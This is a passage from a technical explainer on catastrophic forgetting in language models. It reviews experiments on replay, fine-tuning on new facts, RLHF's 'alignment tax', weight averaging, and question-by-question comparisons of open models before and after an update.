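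In the formula, replay has the same effect as making the model larger. For mathematics problems, which are very different from web text, $B$ is about 9,100 and $\alpha$ is 0.74, so 1% replay multiplies the effective size by about 92 and divides the middle term by about 28. For Wikipedia text ($B = 287$, $\alpha = 0.53$), the same amount of replay only halves that term. The constant $E$, about 0.05, remains in every case. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate, which is higher at the start of the new training than at the end of pretraining.

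In one typical run, 1% replay came to only 600,000 tokens, roughly a ten-thousandth of the pretraining text or less. That is too little to show the model each old fact again, so replay on this scale must work indirectly, by keeping the weights in a region where the model still predicts ordinary text well. An average error doesn't show whether this also preserves a fact with four source pages.

### Learning new facts damages old ones

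Fine-tuning experiments can track individual facts. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) first sorted facts by how reliably a model answered questions about them. They asked each question many times, with different worked examples before it. A fact is "highly known" if the model's most probable answer is always right, and "maybe known" if that answer is only sometimes right. It is "weakly known" if the right answer appears only when less probable answers are sampled at random, and "unknown" if the right answer never appears.

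They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts slowly, and its errors on facts it had known before rose roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts it had learned. Stopping the training early avoided most of the damage, since the model had learned few of the unknown facts by then. Removing the unknown facts from the training data also worked.

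Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, rebuilt this experiment and treated the new errors as forgetting. Their training set contained 8,000 facts the model already knew well and 8,000 it did not know, all simple ones, such as a state's capital or the language of a book. They tested the model on other facts it knew well, which they had left out of training. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, accuracy on these test facts peaked at 93% within two passes through the data, while the model was learning the question format. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts, and levelled off once it had learned them.

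A second run left out the unknown facts and kept everything else the same. Accuracy on the held-out facts stayed at about 96%. So the loss came from the new facts rather than from fine-tuning on questions and answers.

Kaplan and colleagues then looked for ways to prevent it:

| Method | New facts learned | Held-out facts still right |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95% | 78% |
| Changing only the feed-forward layers | 94% | 78% |
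| Changing only the attention layers | 1% | 93% |
| Self-distillation | over 93% | 91% |

Attention layers move information between positions in a text, and feed-forward layers process each position separately. Training only the attention layers protected the old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones. That is useful if a developer wants to teach only a format or a style.

Self-distillation allowed both. The team trained the model briefly on known facts, saved a copy, then continued training on the full data while penalising any difference between the model's next-token probabilities and those of the saved copy. Penalising changes to the weights instead worked much worse, leaving the held-out facts at 78–84%.

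The damage was smaller with more realistic data. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers that contains facts only incidentally. Accuracy on held-out facts ended 2.6 points below its starting level, which is the relevant figure for a user comparing the old version with the new one. It ended 7.4 points below the highest level that any of the runs reached.

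### Why similar names do the most damage

New facts could cause these errors in several ways. Fine-tuning might teach the model to answer confidently whether or not it knows the answer, in which case any unknown facts should do equal harm. New facts might use up the model's limited capacity, in which case only their number should matter. Or they might interfere with old facts that the model represents in a similar way.

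To separate these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model the countries of invented places. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned both kinds completely. Learning a million name-like places lowered its accuracy on real places by up to 39 points, whereas learning the random identifiers lowered it by between 0 and 4 points, however many there were. The identifiers were just as unfamiliar and numerous, so neither habit nor capacity can explain the difference. By Allen-Zhu and Li's estimates, a million such facts would also fill only a few per cent of the model's capacity.

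Names that mixed real pieces with random ones had intermediate effects. With 10,000 new facts, the loss was 2.1 points for pure identifiers, 3.8 and 7.2 for the mixed names, and 10.3 for fully name-like ones. Before fine-tuning, the model's internal representations of the four groups ranked in the same order by similarity to those of real cities.

A simple model of memory gives a reason. Suppose the network represents each subject $x$ by a vector $k_x$ and each answer $y$ by a vector $u_y$, and stores all its facts in one matrix:

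$$W = \sum_x u_{\text{answer}(x)}\,k_x^{\top}.$$

The score of answer $y$ for subject $x$ is $u_y^{\top} W k_x$, and the network gives the answer with the highest score. One training step on a new fact, with subject $j$ and answer $a$, adds $\eta\,(u_a-\bar u)\,k_j^{\top}$ to the matrix. Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u$ is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. For an old subject $h$, this changes the score of answer $y$ by

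$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\;u_a-\bar u\rangle\,\langle k_j,\;k_h\rangle.$$

The last factor is the overlap between the new subject and the old one. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece, because the model represents the two names similarly. Many new facts push in different directions and partly cancel out, but the typical total still grows with the square root of $S$, the sum of the squared overlaps. The model forgets the old fact when a wrong answer overtakes the right one, which is more likely if the right answer had only a small lead.

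The account explains the order of the results better than their size. The measured similarity to real cities was 0.45 for the random identifiers and 0.71 for the name-like places. Taken literally, the account gives an $S$ of about 200,000 for a million identifiers and about 5,000 for 10,000 name-like places, so the identifiers should have done more damage, but they did less. Much of the measured similarity is probably common to everything the model represents and causes no interference. Kaplan and colleagues claim only that the account predicts rankings.

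If this explanation is broadly right, a refresh that adds thousands of pages about other lighthouses is more likely to make the model forget the keeper of Hallin Point than the same amount of text about chemistry. The model should also lose rare facts before common ones, because the correct answer to a question about a rare fact usually has only a small lead over the alternatives. The main experiment did not test this, since the model already knew all the held-out facts well. Kaplan and colleagues also note that some of the errors may occur because the model cannot recall a fact it still stores, which only recovery experiments can settle.

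### Taking smaller steps when the text is unfamiliar

The learning rate is a multiplier in that formula, so smaller steps should do less damage, but the model also learns less from them. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, propose making steps smaller only where the risk of damage is greatest.

One update changes the log probability of an old answer by at most a constant times the learning rate times the size of the gradient, plus a smaller term. (The gradient gives the direction and steepness of the error as the weights change.) The size of the gradient is in turn at most a constant times the square root of the error on the current batch, $L_i$. To leading order, then,

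$$\text{forgetting in step } i \;\le\; C\,\eta_i\sqrt{L_i}.$$

With a fixed learning rate, this bound is highest at the start, when the new text is least familiar. Prashant and colleagues therefore set $\eta_i$ proportional to $1/\sqrt{L_i}$, which keeps the bound constant. In practice they use a running average of the error and cap the learning rate. The bound limits only worst-case forgetting, so the evidence for the method has to come from the experiments.

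In one experiment, a model with 4 billion weights learned the biographies of 200 invented authors. After ordinary fine-tuning, it scored 83.5% on questions about them, but its average on four general tests fell by 9.6 points. With the adaptive learning rate, it scored 83.3% and its general average rose by 0.1 points. With a small fixed rate, its general average fell by 1.5 points, but it scored only 65.8% on the authors. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model prefers true statements to popular misconceptions, its score fell by 2.6 points with the adaptive rate and 13.9 without it. Over three tasks and two models, the adaptive rate reduced the total drop in general test scores by 93%.

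The adaptive rate's benefit for factual knowledge varied between models. Ordinary fine-tuning on the invented authors lowered the 4-billion-weight model's score on the MMLU exam by 19.6 points, while fine-tuning with the adaptive rate lowered it by 0.8. For Llama 3, with 8 billion weights, the losses were 3.6 and 2.6 points. The other three general tests measure common sense and instruction following, and none of the four covers obscure facts.

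### Stating a fact and recognising it

All these measures treat a fact as either known or not. Davidson and colleagues tested the ability to state a fact in answer to a question separately from the ability to recognise whether a proposed answer is correct.

The team invented 150 facts, 25 in each of six areas such as medicine and politics. One was that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. Each fact appeared in ten differently worded training sentences. The team fine-tuned eight models on these sentences, which were all statements, and tested them only with questions. The models had 3 to 14 billion weights and included a smaller and a larger one from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families. To detect models that tend to answer yes regardless of the question, the team asked both whether an answer was correct and whether it was incorrect.

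The models learned to recognise the facts before they could state them. Most could state them after further training, though the small Phi-4 model never fully could. The training error fell smoothly throughout, so it didn't show when either ability appeared.

Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on about 1,000 unrelated sentences based on Wikipedia, with none of the invented facts mixed in. The models' ability to state the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly and levelled off well above zero. Recognition levelled off higher in larger models and in models that had trained on the facts for longer. Error on the original training sentences rose as the models lost the ability to state the facts, and it kept rising after recognition had levelled off.

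The difference between recall and recognition is partly built into the tests. A model that guesses on a yes-or-no question is right about half the time, but it will almost never guess the name "Hoibalbali". To state the name, the model must also pick every token of it from the whole vocabulary, whereas to recognize it, the model only has to prefer a true statement over a false one. The results therefore don't require two separate stores of facts, because a single weakening trace could become too weak for recall before it became too weak for recognition.

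Davidson and colleagues also checked whether the training had affected answers about real things, and found little change. But when a model had to name, for example, the disease that penicillin cures, they counted any answer except the invented one as correct. This scoring would detect invented facts appearing in other answers, but not a loss of real medical knowledge.

### When a fact gets a new answer

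Sometimes the new text contradicts the old. Davidson and colleagues took models that had learned the invented facts and trained them on the same sentences with different answers. The models then gave the new answers and almost never the old ones. But when asked to check an answer, they often accepted both. The new sentences didn't include the information that the old answers were now wrong. Real updates usually omit this too. For example, an article about a new station manager rarely adds that the previous one no longer holds the job.

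Commercial models show traces of the same thing. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 whether a given song held a given place in the Billboard chart in a given week. The models were worse at rejecting a song that had held that place a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. The effect faded as the gap grew to five weeks. With GPT-5.4, it was stronger for songs from earlier weeks.

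This makes a "yes" to the right answer weak evidence by itself in a test of lost knowledge. The model may also answer "yes" to a wrong one, so a tester has to offer both.

### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Only OpenAI and Google can choose what GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 train on, so Davidson and colleagues used differences in press coverage instead. For each year from 2002 to 2024, they asked the models for closing values of the S&P 500 share index, which many outlets report; final scores of NBA basketball games, which get less coverage; and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers, which hardly anyone mentions after the draw. The web also grew over those years, so more text exists about recent events of each kind.

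The models could neither state nor recognise the facts with the thinnest coverage. They could recognise facts with more coverage, and could also state those with more still. They reached this last stage at earlier dates for the share index than for basketball, and did not fully reach it for any year of the lottery. Averaged over the three subjects, GPT-5.4 stated 45% of the facts correctly and judged 73% of proposed answers correctly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 65% and judged 83% correctly. Raising the reasoning effort from low to medium hardly changed how many facts either model could state.

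Some of this gap comes from abstention. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often declined to state a lottery result, but no model declined to judge whether a proposed result was correct. A model that withholds uncertain answers but judges them correctly when they are proposed will seem to have a larger gap than one that always guesses.

The comparison also cannot show forgetting, because it covers each model at only one point in time. A model that lacks a basketball score from 2003 may never have learned it. Davidson and colleagues suggest that if developers train a model on data in chronological order, later text could also weaken its knowledge of older facts. Testing that would require versions of the model from different points in its training.

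### How large the effect is in a commercial update

The experiments with invented and held-out facts leave little doubt that learning new facts can, by itself, make a model unable to state facts it knew. But the size of the losses depends heavily on conditions that researchers choose to make the effect visible. Davidson and colleagues used no replay, and half of Kaplan and colleagues' main training set was facts the model did not know. A developer who refreshes a base model normally mixes old data with the new. In TiC-LM, doing so removed more than 90% of the extra error on older text.

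Other differences could make commercial models forget either less or more than the models in these experiments. Commercial models are much larger, and larger models forgot less in the experiments that compared sizes. But commercial updates also involve much more training. DeepSeek's V3.1 was trained on hundreds of billions of additional tokens, while about 1,000 sentences were enough to make the invented facts disappear from the experimental models' answers. Those facts had also been added recently through fine-tuning, and facts learned in pretraining may behave differently. Davidson and colleagues expect facts in ordinary text to be more fragile than the ones they tested, because their short, varied sentences stated each fact unusually clearly.

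Replay may not protect obscure facts. If a developer refreshes a model like Olmo 3 with 100 billion tokens, half of them drawn at random from the original 5.5 trillion, any given old page has about a 0.9% chance of being replayed. The chance that at least one of the keeper's four pages is replayed is below 4%. Retaining the name would therefore depend on whatever indirect protection the other replayed pages give, which none of these experiments measured for facts so rare. A developer who cares about a particular niche could instead choose its pages for replay deliberately, which would take very few tokens.

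## Alignment-tax studies: what training for helpfulness and safety costs in knowledge

The experiments described so far taught models new facts or trained them on new text. Preference training does little of either because it is meant to change how a model answers, but it can still lower scores on tests unrelated to tone or safety. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "alignment tax" even for a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged. The method puts 14 sample conversations, about 4,600 words in all, before each request to show the model how an assistant behaves. Small models then did worse on language and coding tests, while large ones did about as well as before. The small models can't have lost any knowledge, because they weren't retrained, so a lower score after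 alignment doesn't by itself show that knowledge is gone.

### InstructGPT and the pretraining mix

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked different answers the model gave to the same request. A second network, the reward model, learned to score answers so that the difference between two answers' scores gives the log odds that a rater prefers the first to the second. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the main model to write answers with high scores. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

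The last step maximises

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{pretraining}}\big[\log\pi(z)\big].$$

Here $x$ is a request from the training set $D$, $y$ is the model's answer, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ is the model before reinforcement learning. The reward $r$ is higher for answers that raters would like. The term with $\beta$ penalises answers that have become much more probable than they were under $\pi_0$. The average of the log ratio over answers from $\pi$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The term with $\gamma$ raises the probability of passages $z$ from the pretraining text, so it is a form of replay.

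The table gives scores for the largest version, with 175 billion weights, when the prompt included a few worked examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF without pretraining text | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 (answering from a passage) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| QuAC (the same, in conversation) | 45.4 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| DROP (counting and comparing in a passage) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
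| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The pretraining text removed all of the loss on three of the tests and about three-quarters of it on DROP and translation. Raters liked the answers about as much as before, but reinforcement learning took twice as long.

Ouyang and colleagues raised the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ to 100 times its usual value in the smallest model, but performance on DROP and SQuAD still did not recover, and the reward fell considerably.

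### Why the KL penalty leaves facts exposed

Leave out the pretraining term for a moment, and suppose the model could set its answers to each request separately. The best possible model would then be

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A difference in reward of $d$ between two answers multiplies the odds between them by $e^{d/\beta}$.

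InstructGPT usually set $\beta$, the weight on the KL penalty, to 0.02. Suppose raters slightly prefer a fluent answer with the wrong keeper of Hallin Point to a clumsy one with the right name, by 52.5% to 47.5%. The difference in reward is about 0.1. Dividing by $\beta$ gives 5, so at the optimum the odds shift towards the wrong name by a factor of $e^5$, or about 150. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but the penalty is weak enough for a small preference in style to outweigh a fact that few raters would check.

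OpenAI used about 31,000 requests for reinforcement learning, and most obscure facts never come up in them. The reward and the penalty apply only to those requests. If an update for one of them also changes the answer to a question outside the set, as learning about Bergadena changed the answer for Milan, neither term counters the change. The pretraining term can counter it, within the limits of random replay.

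### Do large models pay the tax?

A month after OpenAI's paper, Anthropic reported much better results for its largest models. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF to models with 13 million to 52 billion weights. The small models scored much lower on standard tests afterwards. The two largest, with 13 and 52 billion weights, improved on average when they answered without worked examples and scored about the same as before when given some.

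Size can't be the whole explanation, since OpenAI's losses occurred in a model more than three times as large. The choice of tests explains some of the difference. Anthropic didn't test translation, SQuAD or DROP, where OpenAI saw large losses. But both teams used HellaSwag, and without worked examples OpenAI's score fell from 78.1 to 74.3 while Anthropic's large models improved.

One possible reason is that OpenAI also trained on written demonstrations, while Anthropic did not. A GPT-3 trained on demonstrations alone scored 75.3 on HellaSwag, so imitation can lower the score without reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues also point out that their 52-billion-weight models wrote the answers that raters compared, which may have made the data suit large models better than small ones.

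Anthropic's large models improved on every test except TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions and the only test that asked for facts from memory without offering a list of options. This is weak evidence that the models lost some recall. Bai and colleagues warn that RLHF narrows the range of a model's answers, so tests with a rigid format can understate its abilities.

### Reading, translating and remembering

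Most of the tests on which researchers found an alignment tax do not measure the knowledge stored in a model's weights. SQuAD, QuAC and DROP supply the passage that contains the answer, so a model could forget niche facts and still do well on them.

A model may score lower on these tests even if it reads as well as before. The tests compare the words of its answer with a short expected answer, using the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's words that match with the share of the expected words that appear. A correct two-word name inside a twelve-word sentence scores only 29%, so an assistant that has learned to answer in full sentences will lose marks for correct answers.

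Without worked examples in the prompt, the 175-billion-weight InstructGPT scored 15.2 on DROP, far below GPT-3's 27.5. With four worked examples, InstructGPT scored 33.3 and GPT-3 scored 35.3. Most of the gap disappeared once the prompt showed what an answer should look like, which suggests that InstructGPT had largely kept the ability to answer the questions.

Translation depends on knowledge stored in the weights, but mainly knowledge of common words and grammar, which appear constantly in pretraining data. Ouyang and colleagues also asked questions from TruthfulQA without supplying a passage, and InstructGPT did much better on them than GPT-3. But those questions target popular misconceptions, and a noncommittal answer can count as truthful, so a model can also score better by abstaining more often.

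### What ChatGLM lost

*ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024) describes side effects of RLHF in ChatGLM, a commercial Chinese assistant. Supervised fine-tuning had taught the model to give its name as ChatGLM. After RLHF, it called itself "an AI assistant" when asked "who are you?" It also made errors in JSON, a data format that other programs need to read.

The lost name is a small example of a generic phrase replacing a specific fact. Hou and colleagues suggest that this happened because RLHF used different data from the fine-tuning stage and because the reward model may not be sensitive to such fine details. Their reward model matched human raters on only 65% of pairs. As a remedy, they added a next-token loss on a small set of human-written answers for particular tasks. This resembles OpenAI's pretraining mix, but it protects only what the developer thinks to include. They did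 not measure its effect separately.

Their results on broader knowledge questions were mixed. GPT-4 rated the 32-billion-parameter model's professional knowledge at 7.47 out of 10 before RLHF and 7.27 after it, while the score for open questions rose from 7.13 to 8.18. Human raters compared answers to 50 knowledge questions and preferred the RLHF version in 36% of cases and the earlier one in 14%, with the rest tied. The RLHF version's answers were also about a quarter longer, and a preferred answer doesn't necessarily contain more correct facts.

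### Averaging the weights from before and after

A developer who can't replay the pretraining data needs another way to limit the alignment tax. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared several methods on OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on conversations to get a baseline. Then they repeatedly had the model write several answers to each request and trained it on the ones with the highest reward.

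As the reward rose, scores for translation and reading comprehension fell steadily. Scores for what the team calls common-sense questions, which include school science, rose at first and then fell. The size of the loss depends on how far a developer pushes the reward, so Lin and colleagues plot test scores against reward. They get a trade-off curve for each method by varying its strength, and a method is better if it has higher test scores at the same reward.

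They tried stopping early, penalising changes to the weights or the outputs, and restricting updates to a small number of adjustable numbers. Simple averaging beat nearly all of these:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta.$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the weights before RLHF and $\theta$ is the weights after it. Averaging them requires no old data or further training. It also beat replay on two of three groups of tests, even when the replayed text was four times the size of the RLHF data. The replayed text was still only about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

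The explanation Lin and colleagues offer is that the two models rely on partly different clues. In their simplified analysis, each model uses $n$ clues, each of which fails with probability $p$, and the models share $n_o$ of them. For two similar tasks, the accuracy of the averaged model rises with

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,(1-p)\,n}{\sqrt{n+n_o}}.$$

If the models share all their clues, this equals $(1-p)\sqrt n$, the same as for one model. If they share none, it is $\sqrt2$ times as large, because independent clues rarely fail together. The benefit depends on the tasks being similar, which is more plausible in a network's early layers, where most tasks need the same representations of words. In the experiments, averaging only the first 8 of the 26 layers improved both the reward and the test scores.

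The team then let the early, middle and late layers have different values of $\alpha$. With an average $\alpha$ of 0.2, this raised the scores of Zephyr-7B-β, another open assistant, from 37.5 to 38.9 on reading comprehension and from 36.6 to 37.2 on translation. Its win rate in a comparison of answers also rose, from 8.1% to 9.3%.

Averaging might help with isolated facts for a simpler reason. In the matrix model of memory from the previous section, an answer's score is linear in the weights. Suppose the right name leads the best wrong one by $m$ before RLHF, and the full update reduces that lead by $d$. If averaging keeps a fraction $\alpha$ of the update, the lead becomes $m-\alpha d$. With $\alpha=0.2$, the model keeps the fact unless $d$ is more than five times $m$. However, real networks are not linear, and Lin and colleagues did not test obscure facts. Harmon and colleagues later found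 that merging weights does not reliably prevent forgetting.

### Why reinforcement learning seems to forget less

Two studies from 2025 compared reinforcement learning on checkable tasks with supervised fine-tuning. Both found that reinforcement learning forgets much less. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained models with 1 to 8 billion weights on one kind of task and measured the average loss on others, including mathematics and safety tests. These are the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, in percentage points:

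| Training task | Fine-tuning: gain on the task | Fine-tuning: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain on the task | Reinforcement: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| MMLU exam questions | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

In the fine-tuning runs, the model imitated answers from a larger model. In the reinforcement learning runs, it trained on its own current attempts (on-policy data). Chen and colleagues found that removing the KL penalty made little difference in most cases, so the penalty can't be the main protection against forgetting. Models trained with a simpler form of reinforcement learning learned less but also forgot little.

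Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, likewise trace the advantage to on-policy data. They also propose that, whatever the training method, forgetting depends on how far the model's answers on the new task diverge from those of the starting model.

A calculation shows why on-policy training keeps a model close to its original distribution. Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of four and is then trained to solve it every time. If it learns to produce only its own correct attempts, in their original proportions, the new distribution has a KL divergence of $\log 4\approx1.4$ from the old one. If it learns instead to copy an expert's solution that it would originally have written only once in a million attempts, the divergence is $\log 10^6\approx13.8$.

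Shenfeld and colleagues tested the idea in a small image network that learned to tell odd digits from even ones after learning to recognise clothing. The divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the change in the weights explained at most 58%. Supervised training on the correct labels calculated to produce the least divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which is good evidence that the data matter more than the algorithm. In language models, the divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

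Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship. Across their runs with two small models, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so divergence accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. Reinforcement learning always produced the least divergence and the least forgetting. They also tested two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, one on a larger model's answers and one on the starting model's own correct answers. But in four of the six comparisons between these two, the run with more divergence showed less forgetting.

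The 27% and the 71% are not directly comparable, because Chen and colleagues fitted a straight line across tasks whose divergences ranged from below 1 to above 1,000, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a curve. Still, the reversals within single tasks are hard to reconcile with a general law. I think divergence is useful for distinguishing gentle training from drastic training, but too crude to rank two methods that both change the model a lot.

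Fine-tuning on the starting model's own correct answers caused heavy forgetting, although by the calculation above it should have caused little. This was perhaps partly because the model saw a small, fixed set of its answers repeatedly and memorised them. When Chen and colleagues had the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data, most of the forgetting disappeared. In their simulations, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the target behaviour was far from anything the model already did, and commercial training runs are far longer than the two passes through about 10,000 examples in these experiments.

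Neither study tested long-tail facts. Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting with general tests such as MMLU, HellaSwag and programming problems, and the other work in this section, from InstructGPT to ChatGLM, didn't test long-tail facts either. A small divergence on mathematics problems is therefore little evidence that a model can still answer a question about the keeper of Hallin Point. Researchers could test this directly, with little compute, by asking the models from either study the obscure questions in PopQA before and after training and counting the negative flips.

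## Question-by-question comparisons of open models before and after an update

Some developers publish a model's weights from both before and after a training step. Anyone can then put the same questions to both versions and count the negative flips. Harmon and colleagues did this for nearly 30 pairs of open models and found that a model can lose and gain many answers while its average score stays steady. For example, when Meta turned its Llama 3.1 base model with 8 billion weights into an assistant, the share of questions it knew, corrected for guessing, rose from 54.5% to 55.1%. The model lost the answers to 10.8% of the questions and gained the answers to another 11.4%.

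The two overall scores alone leave the number of losses wide open. If accuracy goes from $a$ to $b$, the share $F$ of questions that went from right to wrong can be anything in the range

$$\max(0,\,a-b)\;\le\;F\;\le\;\min(a,\,1-b).$$

A fall from 80% to 70% is therefore compatible with losing anywhere from 10% to 30% of the questions.

### Correcting for lucky guesses

Most of these comparisons use multiple-choice tests, so Harmon and colleagues subtract the share of flips that their formula for lucky guesses, $F_{\text{chance}}$, predicts, and count a negative result as zero. Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70% and no question goes from wrong to right, so that raw forgetting is 10 points. A model that guesses wrong on 20% of questions should also have guessed right on $0.2/3$, or 6.7%. The new version gets 30% of all questions wrong, so the expected number of chance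 flips is $(0.2/3)\times0.3$, or 2 points. That leaves 8 points of real forgetting. (The paper's own text gives "about 6%" for this example, but its formula gives 8.)

The formula assumes that the new version does as well on the old version's lucky guesses as on any other question. This is optimistic, because questions that one version has to guess are usually hard for the next one too. Suppose training changes nothing, accuracy stays at 80%, and the model guesses afresh each time. It then recalls 73.3% of the answers and guesses on the other 26.7%. A quarter of the guesses are right the first time, and three-quarters of those are wrong the second time, so 5% of all questions flip from right to wrong by chance. The formula gives only 1.3% and would count the rest as forgetting. But two versions with a common ancestor may well make the same guess, which makes chance flips less common.

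As a check, Harmon and colleagues ran each test at least three times and counted only the questions on which the runs agreed. The overall trends were the same. Comparisons between models are therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

### What each training stage costs

The tests came from 12 public benchmarks, which divide into about 100 subjects. The final version of the paper adds six sets of mathematics problems. Assistants could reason at length before answering. Prompts for base models began with a few worked examples of the format.

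The table gives losses and gains as percentages of all questions, corrected for guessing. The last column shows the losses divided by the share of questions the old model knew, which is a corrected negative flip rate. Qwen2.5 is a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Instruction tuning is the basic post-training that makes a base model follow requests.

| Training step | Models | Lost | Gained | Lost, as a share of what the old model knew |
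|---|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining, on code | Qwen2.5 Coder, 3–32 billion weights | 6.4–8.0 | 4.2–6.2 | 9–13% |
| More pretraining, on mathematics | Qwen2.5 Math, 7 billion | 12.9 | 6.3 | 21% |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5, 3–32 billion | 6.7–8.5 | 8.2–11.0 | 9–17% |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10.8 | 11.4 | 20% |
| Reasoning training on a base model | QwQ and three DeepSeek-R1 distillations, 7–32 billion | 5.4–9.3 | 10.0–15.4 | 7–17% |
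| Reasoning training on an assistant, little data | s1.1 and LIMO, 7–32 billion | 2.6–7.7 | 5.8–9.1 | 3–12% |
| Reasoning training on an assistant, much data | Seven models, 7–32 billion | 1.3–28.8 | 1.4–9.7 | 2–53% |

Harmon and colleagues call a loss of 10–20% of all questions moderate and a smaller loss low, so most of these losses are low. Larger models tend to lose less knowledge. The smallest Qwen2.5 model lost 17% of its knowledge in instruction tuning, and the largest lost 9%.

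The last row has a wide range because its models had very different training data. OpenMath2, trained on mathematics, lost 53% of what it had known. Among models with 7 billion weights, one trained on code reasoning lost 28%, while two OpenThinker models, trained on a broader mix, lost 14% and 20%. INTELLECT-2 lost only 2% and gained almost nothing, so training seems to have changed it very little.

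Harmon and colleagues found no systematic difference between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This seems to conflict with controlled experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Shenfeld and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting. But the released models also differ in their starting points, subjects and amounts of data, and there are so few of them that these differences could easily hide an effect of the training method.

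Averaging the weights from before and after training, which had reduced the alignment tax in Lin and colleagues' experiments, did not reliably help. The distance between the two sets of weights may explain why. For OpenThinker, the change in the weights was 1.8% as large as the original weights, and averaging improved the scores slightly. For its successor, OpenThinker3, the figure was about 20%, and the averaged model often repeated words or phrases without giving an answer. For Qwen2.5 Coder, it was 87%, and averaging weakened many of the abilities of both the original and the updated model.

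### The peaks in "culture" and "knowledge"

Instruction tuning caused the heaviest losses in two groups of tests that Harmon and colleagues label culture and knowledge. The Llama assistant lost 25.3% of the culture questions and 20.6% of the knowledge questions, but only 5.9% of those on science and technology. Size didn't help much here. From smallest to largest, the Qwen2.5 assistants lost 6.8%, 15.0%, 23.4% and 15.3% of the knowledge questions.

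The "Culture" group consists of judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible and choosing a film to recommend to someone who liked certain others. The "Knowledge" group combines general-knowledge questions from MMLU with counting the objects in a list and answering questions about a short story in the prompt. A model could do worse at all of these except the MMLU questions without forgetting any facts, so these results are not direct evidence that post-training damages factual knowledge.

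The liberal arts group, which includes MMLU's questions on history, geography and law, is the closest to plain factual knowledge. The Qwen2.5 assistants lost correct answers to between 5.3% and 8.7% of the questions in this group, or 6–13% of those the base models had answered correctly. The Llama assistant lost 12% of its base model's correct answers.

Some of the recorded losses are also formatting problems. When asked who was president of the United States, a model trained on code may reply with a program that contains the answer. Other code models gave a number when the test required the letter of an option. A version of Qwen2.5 Math with further post-training showed a 43% loss of prior knowledge, largely because it ignored the prompt and sometimes produced random text in several languages. When Harmon and colleagues extracted the answers with another language model instead of a fixed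 text-matching rule, the most extreme results became milder, but the general trends remained.

The prompt also greatly affected the results. The Qwen2.5 models with extra pretraining on code or mathematics seemed to forget a great deal when they answered without worked examples, but far less when the prompt included some. Harmon and colleagues therefore warn that their measure may count knowledge as forgotten when the model still has it but the prompt fails to bring it out.

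*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these possibilities by testing what a model can do, what it does by default and whether it follows a required format. In models with up to 80 billion weights, it found marked changes in default behaviour and robustness as well as in stored knowledge. Instruction tuning caused the largest relative changes. Preference training caused smaller ones and partly restored abilities that had seemed lost, which suggests that the earlier training had not erased them.

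### From one released version to the next

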